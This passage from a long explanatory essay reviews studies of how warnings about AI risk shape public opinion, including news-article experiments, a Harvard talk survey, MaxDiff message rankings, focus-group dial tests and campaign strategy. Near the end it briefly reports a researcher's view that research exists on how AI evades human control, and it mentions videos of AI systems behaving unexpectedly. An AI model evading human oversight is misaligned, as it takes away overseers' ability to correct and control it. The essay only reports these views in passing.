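The reverse may not be true. Stories about deepfakes and lost jobs might make extinction seem like a distraction, or they might make every danger from AI more believable. Campaigners who hope to win people over by talking about present harms need to know which, but the results in the table don't show this.

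### Full articles

Five headlines are not much to read. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used mock news articles of a little over 400 words. In May 2024, 877 Americans read an article about AI's risks, 829 read one titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and a control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

People then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. The article about risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised it by 0.40. Support for further development fell by 0.67 points after the first and rose by 0.24 after the second. (The journal prints exactly the same two figures for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

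The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation, by a smaller 0.21 points. The article about benefits didn't reduce that support, so an optimistic message can make people like AI more without making them want less regulation.

Reading about AI's risks also made people less confident that science in general solves more problems than it creates. The drop was only 0.22 points, but a campaign that relies on scientists as messengers could weaken its own best argument if it damages trust in science.

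These results are better evidence about warnings of present harms than about warnings of catastrophe, because the article discussed topics such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The effects may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, a rule that could not remove anyone from the control group. This left the other two groups with people who were willing to read, who may differ from the average person in the control group and would presumably react more strongly than someone who skipped the text.

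A much shorter warning had much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested short texts and pictures in a national online survey. One text was a single sentence saying that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who saw this sentence, 59 percent among those who saw a positive one, and 58 percent among those who saw neither. A longer text may persuade people better because it gives them reasons, but the two experiments were also several years apart and used different warnings, so length may not explain the difference.

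### Words that make AI sound human

People who write about AI often use anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person, such as saying that a model "thinks", "wants" something or "hallucinates". Some critics believe this exaggerates what AI can do and so increases both hype and fear. If they are right, a campaign's choice of verbs could have much of the same effect on readers as its arguments.

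Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They edited neutral articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch, into two versions with the same content. For example, one version says nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the two versions.

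The choice of words made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Campaigners who write that a model "wants" to survive may be philosophically careless, but the verb alone probably isn't what frightens readers. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of hearing AI described this way.

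The researchers also tested whether reading could change people's answers in a single sitting. They made a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One extract compares the power AI may soon have to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read the packet came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

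Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if people's answers changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A very high Bayes factor means that people's answers almost certainly changed, but not that they changed a lot or that the packet was the reason.

The packet probably caused the change in views about society, since the question was the same both times and little else happened in between. The result on safety testing is less certain because people answered different questions about testing before and after they read, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set covered harms that are harder to test for, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The people who read neutral articles answered the same questions and could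 have served as a control group, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers.

The packet didn't much change opinions about whether AI will replace workers or how much blame users and developers deserve for harm. It's unclear whether it changed opinions about the risk of humans losing control of AI, the danger that matters most to the campaigns. With only 97 readers, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

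### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

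People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven bands, so the smallest possible rise was from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

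The audience was far from typical even before Soares spoke, because it was self-selected. People chose whether to attend, and a talk about human extinction attracts those who already take the idea seriously. The audience's median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

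Self-selection may have affected the second survey too. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both. If some of the unconvinced left early or didn't answer again, the 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

Kestin and Soares support their findings with likelihood ratios, some of them very large. For example, of the 15 people who had little previous knowledge of the subject, 9 changed their estimate, all upwards. If each was equally likely to move up or down, the chance that all 9 would move up is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the paper reports a ratio of 512 to 1.

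This is strong evidence that the upward movement wasn't random, but it doesn't show what caused it. Good arguments would produce nine upward moves, but so could politeness towards a guest speaker or the mood of a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, and hope that anonymous polling reduced it. One of them gave the talk, so they had more reason than most researchers to want it to have worked.

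People who reported less previous knowledge changed their views more. The average rise was 12 points among those with little previous knowledge and 3 among those with a great deal, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and the other eight didn't change. Politeness doesn't easily explain this, because experts are presumably as polite as anybody else. We would expect this pattern if the arguments were partly responsible for the change, since experts had heard them before. But people were asked about their previous knowledge at the end of the evening, so some of those who found the talk eye-opening may have decided only then that they had known little.

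### Asking people whether they have changed

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study of 500 American and Dutch people, run by a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. Each participant read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

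The study had no control group to compare with the 6.8-point rise. Some of the rise may come from demand effects, which occur when people work out what a researcher hopes to find and give that answer. Participants estimated the risk of extinction, watched a frightening video about it and then saw the same question again, so they could guess what the video was for. Paid participants may want to be helpful, or may think that repeating their first answer would make them look inattentive. A control group that watched a frightening video about asteroids would be under some of the same pressure, so the difference between the groups would be a better measure of the original video's effect.

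The group also reports that awareness increased in 40 percent of participants, but this figure is even weaker. It includes everyone who, after the video or article, ranked AI higher on a list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list. The group counted people who moved AI down the list as showing no effect. If everyone had reshuffled their answers at random, this method would still have shown a rise in awareness.

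The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory study warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and said that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but they balanced their samples for ideology and gender, and random assignment made their groups comparable.

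Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used an even weaker method in *Effective AI Outreach*. He had 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks, then asked them whether the reading had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said it had made them more concerned, and 81 percent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

The participants did not report their concern before reading, so the study depends on how well they could judge their own change of mind. A person who was already very worried might answer "much more concerned" to show agreement with the text. The choices also favoured a positive result, with three answers for becoming more concerned, one for no change and one for becoming less concerned. People choosing at random would have said they were more concerned 60 percent of the time.

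Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had tried out the survey first and may have known how much he cared about the subject. Wilson calls it a "definitive finding" that short texts can change people's concern about AI. The conclusion is probably right, because the randomised experiments support it, but his pilot alone is weak evidence.

### Fear and the belief that something can be done

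Health campaigns used fear appeals long before AI campaigns did. A fear appeal is a message that presents a serious threat and recommends a way to reduce it. The most widely used theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains, the model predicts that a threat leads people to protect themselves only if they also believe that the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and that they are capable of taking it (self-efficacy).

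People who lack either belief are still afraid, so they try to reduce their fear instead of the danger. They may avoid the subject, decide that the threat is exaggerated or turn against whoever warned them. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute similar avoidance to thoughts of death, but in the extended parallel process model it depends on whether people think they can escape the danger.

Suppose Dana, the nurse from Ohio, gets a leaflet saying that AI could kill her children. If it also names a bill on safety testing and gives her senator's phone number, and she thinks senators listen to calls, she may call. If she thinks the companies will do as they please, calling seems pointless, and the easiest way to feel better is to conclude that the people behind the leaflet are cranks. According to the model, a more frightening leaflet would make her more likely to call if she thinks calling could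 help, and more likely to dismiss the warning if she thinks it's pointless.

This kind of message is difficult to apply to AI. A vaccine takes a few minutes and protects the person who gets it, whereas calling a senator about AI protects people only if many others call too, and even that may not be enough.

Researchers disagree about how well fear appeals work, even for health. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the disagreement back decades and notes that official bodies are divided too. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Some opponents think fear appeals work only in very rare cases and otherwise make people defensive.

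Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, haven't ended the dispute. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, cites one which found that fear appeals based on the model had positive effects on health behaviour. But *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people better than messages about the drawbacks of not doing so. That comparison is only partly about fear, because a message can mention a loss without frightening people, as when it warns that those who don't floss will miss out on healthy gums.

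Fear may also affect behaviour less directly than campaigners assume. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety messages, discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's view that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have done. For example, a driver who scares himself by overtaking on a bend may not do it again. A poster can't give him that experience, and people warned about superintelligence have no past mistake with it to learn from.

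The closest test of these ideas for AI comes from a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the risk, which the frightening one left out.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles could be due to chance.

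Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, as the model predicts. But this belief wasn't randomly assigned, and people who like regulation are more likely to say that it works, whatever they have just read. A better test would give everyone the same frightening article and vary only a final paragraph about whether regulation can succeed. Johanna also calls the work "highly imperfect" and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each mood, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences.

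Even so, the result for the pause counts against the view that fear always backfires, since the readers who felt most afraid were more willing to support this drastic policy. But telling a researcher that one supports a pause is easy, and the model is about what people do when acting requires some sacrifice.

### How long the effect lasts, and whether anyone acts

The studies of AI warnings described here measured people's views soon after the message, and none reports surveying the same people again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long its effect lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied to its result, about 3 of the 6.8 points would remain. There is no particular reason to expect the same fraction for a message about extinction, which people may remember because it is strange or forget because nothing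 in their daily lives reminds them of it.

The effect of a single reading may also understate what a campaign can do, because real campaigns repeat their message. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts them as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. A member of the group, commenting on Johanna's post, said that 7 percent were aware in early 2023 and 12 percent in the middle of that year.

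The pause letter and the statement on extinction came out in those months, so repeated warnings may have had some effect outside experiments, though the spread of ChatGPT could also explain the rise. Despite the publicity, nearly nine in ten people still didn't think of AI when asked about extinction.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. The frightening and hopeful articles both strengthened these intentions, but only slightly, and many people who intend to read about something never do. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among the 19 outcomes they measured across their experiments, but the results in their article are about beliefs.

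Health researchers have the same difficulty. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and, to a lesser extent, their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the frightening version made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

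Trippenbach and colleagues claim that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, which would fit this pattern of larger effects on opinions than on actions. But they have no comparison with what would have happened if the campaigns had said nothing, or had talked only about jobs. Surveys of a few hundred people could also miss the kind of action that matters most. If a warning led one reader in a thousand to phone a senator, an experiment with 500 readers would probably record no calls, even though a million readers would make about a thousand.

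## Which messages people find most compelling

Most experiments on AI warnings compare a warning with no warning, but a campaign that has money for only one leaflet has to choose between warnings. In October 2025, three organisations asked Americans to compare messages about AI: the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This is fairly good evidence of which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence that a campaign against superintelligence should talk about jobs.

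### How to rank 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This polling method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

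Suppose Dana, the nurse from Ohio, sees one message each about layoffs, children, biological weapons and extinction, and picks layoffs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two choices give the results of five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of children and biological weapons unknown. If she had rated each message from one to ten instead, she might have given them all an eight, whereas MaxDiff doesn't let her call all four compelling. Ratings are also hard to compare between people because some give high marks more freely than others.

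The questions displayed 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in total, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,543 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times (invented numbers), its score would be (1,200 − 600)/3,543, or about 0.17. A message picked as most compelling every time it appeared would score 1, and one always picked as least compelling would score −1. A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores.

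### Jobs and children first, extinction last

The respondents came from five online panels and answered on 20 and 21 October. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

| Theme | Result among all respondents | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
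| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest score | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Messages about children also came second among people without children. All three did well, so a campaign that writes its own leaflet about children is perhaps less likely to produce an ineffective one.

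A single message pulled down the score of the whole mental health theme. People strongly disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The theme's other two messages averaged about zero, which means that people picked them as most and least compelling almost equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than the way it makes its point. They may be right, but three messages are a small sample of what someone could write about extinction, and a better writer might have written more compelling ones.

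Existential risk scored poorly in most demographic groups, but not all. In the summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but their detailed results put it worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults. That exception could be due to chance, because a poll of 1,063 people includes few under 25. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article about whether campaigners should seek a broader base, repeats the stronger claim. It also reports the result as a ranking of the public's concerns about AI, although the poll ranked messages.

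The themes overlap in real life. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes parents who worry that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. A message about that fear would fit both the most compelling theme and the least compelling one.

### What the ranking leaves out

Each MaxDiff question adds one vote for a message and one against, so the 18 scores average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all the messages are very persuasive or none are. Each score also depends on which other messages were tested. If the researchers had replaced the messages about jobs with three dull ones about copyright, the score for extinction would probably have risen without anyone becoming more worried about it. The six themes did not include the environment or data centres, although data centres have drawn more organised local opposition than anything else connected with AI.

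People can also find a message compelling without changing their minds. Dana may choose the message about layoffs because she already agrees with it. The message about extinction may be new to her and change her mind a little, even if she thinks it is the weakest of the four.

An experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that this difference matters. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. In the MaxDiff test, however, vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk, at least for jobs and children. People may find a story moving on its own but prefer a plain statement when they see both.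 The two studies also used different messages, which could also explain the conflicting results.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but their test did not require participants to do either. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would prompt such action. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A leaflet about layoffs might therefore lead someone to enroll in a course rather than put pressure on a politician.

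All four authors work for organisations that want to influence the debate over AI. They also want to reduce catastrophic risks, so they would gain nothing from recommending a message that fails. But they present the test as validation of an argument they had already made from psychology, and they chose the messages. People who expect messages about extinction to be unpersuasive may unintentionally write weaker ones.

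### A British test with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to randomly divide people into eight groups, vary the AI harm they hear about, and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group.

The lab ran a trial of this kind with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act. Jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index probably gives the best theme 100 and scores the others relative to it, so a score of 14 doesn't mean 14 percent of people acted.

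Messages about extinction ranked last in two studies that used different methods in different countries, which makes the result more believable than if only one study had found it. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. The American study didn't test environmental messages, so we don't know whether Americans would have preferred them too.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence of action than a stated intention, although signing at the end of a survey takes very little effort. The overall figure doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but it may not have caused it, because participants weren't assigned to feel angry and those who already wanted to act may have been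 angrier to begin with.

In a separate online experiment, Brodeur and his co-authors tested messages about AI and energy use and found that negative ones increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

### Choosing an audience

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They used Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, in which people answered 15 questions by placing themselves between two opposite statements. Some answers were correlated, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into indices. Otherwise, for example, five similar questions about the economy would have counted five times as much as one about relationships.

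Each person's indices can be plotted as a point, and people with similar views will be close together. A computer looked for clouds of points, adjusting each cloud's position, size and shape to make the real answers as probable as possible. Adding clouds almost always improves the fit, so the researchers penalised complexity and settled on 20 clouds, or segments. They put each person in the segment they most probably belonged to, then picked five segments whose members were more worried about AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

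They would address two of these groups first. The Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI enthusiastically and join protests much more often than average. They are also twice as likely as others to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation of AI.

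These descriptions may help a campaign decide where to advertise. Age and income alone might not help much, at least in Britain, where *UK Compass*, a study of 2,774 adults, found broadly consistent views of AI across demographic groups. But the American message test used a different sample, so it doesn't show which messages either of Seismic's favoured segments finds most compelling. The World Guardians, who already worry about climate change and war, might mind a message about catastrophe less than most people.

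A campaign aimed at people who already protest and sign petitions may get a large response, but some of those people would have acted without it.

### What focus groups made of the Hugging Face break-in

A campaign can cover more than one subject if it has more than a sentence to work with. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that heard a whole argument about AI. The firm held them on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing, so researchers can see which passages won them over and which put them off.

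Engagious found that one order of argument worked with all four kinds of group. The script began with problems people already knew about, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then used the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of an emerging problem. After that it moved to catastrophes people might cause with AI, then to people using AI to gain control over others, and finally to AI as a threat in itself. It ended with six proposed policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents and be able to switch their systems off in a crisis, and the government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

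The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The full extent of the break-in became public between the two rounds, so Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of it. People who had treated catastrophe as conjecture now took it more seriously. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

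Engagious believes a real example made the difference. This is plausible, but the reason may be simpler than the availability heuristic. The break-in was new evidence for most of these people, so they had good reason to update their views, whereas with an executive's warning they had only his word. Conservatives may also have distrusted these particular executives or suspected them of advertising. That would fit Brodeur's finding that scientists and journalists, who have no product to sell, were about equally persuasive.

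But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the second version, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made the argument easier to accept. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Users had rejected the original claim because they didn't think it was true of themselves. Any of these changes could have helped, as could news about AI in the weeks between the rounds.

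The focus groups are even weaker evidence for putting the arguments in this order. Engagious expected from the start to have to begin with present problems, and it describes no group that heard about catastrophe first. This order worked, but another might have worked as well.

Engagious doesn't name a sponsor for the research or say how many people took part. It calls its main script "pro-safety", so the client may have been someone who wants regulation, but this is a guess. Focus groups are usually small, and the participants in these were not a random sample of Americans. The results are useful for finding out why people reject an argument, but not for estimating how many would.

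Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side. People doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious describes many of the script's arguments as weak, so the comparison is limited evidence of how the pro-safety script would do against a capable opponent.

In the July findings, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred these policies to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. A campaign for incident reports and safety tests may therefore not need to convince people that AI could end humanity, but a campaign to ban superintelligence probably does, since lost jobs and noisy data centres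 are poor reasons for such a ban.

### The case for starting with present harms

Campaigners disagree partly about which messages are honest and partly about which ones work. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for emphasising present harms, mainly by comparing how many people each kind of campaign attracts. In February 2026, about 300 people came to the largest protest so far by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction. In the same period, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The essay argues that campaigners can work with people like those who signed without sharing their reasons: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

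The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, and people do more about a building next to their homes than about a distant one. The essay also says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite the warnings. It cites the Seismic Foundation, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, describe this concern as steady at around 60 percent. The figures presumably come from different questions, so they are not good evidence that the warnings backfired.

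Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws against present harms can also reduce larger ones. In their example, if a government responded to suicides linked to chatbots with safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, it could later use the same rules and inspectors against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single political cause, the environment.

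The essay cites a British precedent, the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who died after Instagram's algorithm had shown her harmful content. His campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than the material she saw. The essay calls the overlap with rules for advanced AI its "least proven claim". Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that public pressure could stall at age limits or parental controls, and that campaigners would have to deliberately link each present harm to broader rules.

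Some campaigners see present harms as a way to introduce people to existential risk rather than a substitute for it. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about that risk, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that people's worries about jobs and children don't mean "that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Some groups already take this approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some online videos backed by AI safety groups show existing systems behaving unexpectedly instead of discussing the direst forecasts.

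### The case for saying it plainly

Wilson thinks that most people are unconcerned about superintelligence because nobody has explained it to them. In his pilot study, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her version, an eight-year-old inherits a large company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest candidates from those who are only pretending. After reading Wilson's text, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot's weak method makes these percentages doubtful, but the text shows that it is possible to explain the danger in plain, concrete terms.

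In 2025, Nate Soares argued instead that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a campaigner who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches them that the subject is embarrassing. If he is right, years of hesitant warnings may explain some of the poor results for messages about extinction. This is hard to test by showing people a sentence on a screen, because text has no tone of voice.

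A plain warning is also more closely connected to the policy some campaigners want. The writer Anton Leicht, who opposes any mass movement for AI safety, worries that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will drop existential risk, because the demands that attract a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the law will leave out the concerns of people who stay out of politics. Both could be right, since a group needs supporters to have much influence but may end up influencing the wrong law if those supporters want something else.

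Sherman's own history is slight evidence in favour of plain warnings. He became involved after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which said that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act, but consider those people unusual. They are probably right, but a movement needs some unusually committed people, and a message that most people dislike may be the best way to find them. An average score based on clicks can't show this, because it gives a future organiser's click the same weight as a mildly interested person's.

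The disagreement depends on how many people a message moves to act and what those people then ask for. Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 leaflets about jobs and 10,000 about extinction (again, the numbers are invented). The jobs leaflets lead 40 people to call their senator, but only 5 of them ask for limits on superintelligence. The extinction leaflets lead to 10 calls, all asking for those limits. The jobs leaflets produce four times as many calls but half as many of the calls the campaign wanted. If 15 of the 40 callers had asked for limits on superintelligence, the jobs leaflets would have done better on both measures.

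### An experiment that could decide between them

Neither the MaxDiff test nor the focus groups measured both of those numbers, but a randomised trial could. Researchers would give one group a text about present harms and another a text about extinction. Two more groups would read about both, one starting with present harms and the other with extinction. A control group would read about something unrelated. All the texts would be the same length.

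Everyone would then have the chance to write to a representative about two real bills, one dealing only with a present harm, for example by setting an age limit for chatbots, and the other restricting the development of superintelligence. The researchers would count the messages sent and contact the participants again some months later to see who was still involved.

If people who read only about present harms wrote about the second bill more often than people who read only about extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues would have good evidence for their strategy. If the present-harms readers wrote mostly about chatbots, Leicht's worry would look justified. Sherman's "side roads" approach would gain support if the text that put present harms before extinction produced more messages about superintelligence than any other text. Comparing the two mixed texts would also test whether order matters,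 which the Engagious groups did not.

One badly written text could still spoil the result, as the sentence about the therapist did for mental health. Argyle and co-authors (2025) suggest using language models to write many variations of an argument in a consistent tone and format. With a hundred versions of each text, no single badly written sentence would affect the result much.

The trial would have to be large because few people write to politicians. If 1 percent of the control group wrote and a message raised this to 1.5 percent, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A trial with five groups would need nearly 39,000 people, many times more than Social Change Lab recruited.

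Climate researchers have shown that larger trials are possible. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The experiment tested whether an urgent instruction or a polite invitation led more people to engage with local climate events. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested ways to increase public, political and financial advocacy on climate. An AI campaign could copy the Facebook experiment at little extra cost, because it already pays for advertisements and would only need to randomize who sees which one.

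Even this trial would miss some effects of a broader campaign. For example, a union that joined because of jobs might later persuade its members to oppose superintelligence, and a few messages sent by individuals would not reveal that. To test for such effects, campaigners could use different messages in randomly chosen towns and compare how many local groups were still active a year later.

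## How campaign organisations work and whom they reach

Until about 2023, most people who worried about losing control of AI had no use for experiments on public messages because they were trying to persuade researchers and officials rather than the public. Some of the organisations that now buy advertisements and sponsor videos started out doing the same.

### Why campaigners used to leave the public alone

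The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Their grants helped train people who then found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Campaigners had several reasons to focus on decision-makers rather than the public. A few hundred people made most of the decisions about advanced AI, and talking to them directly was cheaper than advertising to a whole country. Campaigners had reason to fear that a mass audience would turn their argument into a story about killer robots, as reporters did with the open letter of 2015, and that serious researchers would then avoid the subject. If AI safety became one party's cause, the other might oppose it for that reason. Publicity could also increase the danger, because a government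 that heard how powerful superintelligence would be might decide to build it first.

That last fear was reasonable, but it applied to elites as much as to the public. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about what Google might do with advanced AI, and OpenAI became one of Google's main competitors in building it.

By the summer of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and they kept building more powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, came to think that plenty of research existed on how AI evades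 human control but too few people could explain it. Growing anger at AI companies on the left and the right also made the public more receptive to campaigners.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its focus more than most groups did. It mainly did technical research from 2000 until about 2022, but in 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus. In its communications strategy, MIRI accepted that officials might discount its blunt warnings or stop inviting it for a while, and hoped to earn a reputation as "straight shooters" in return. A group that depends on private access to officials has good reason to avoid such bluntness.

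### Six organisations and their plans

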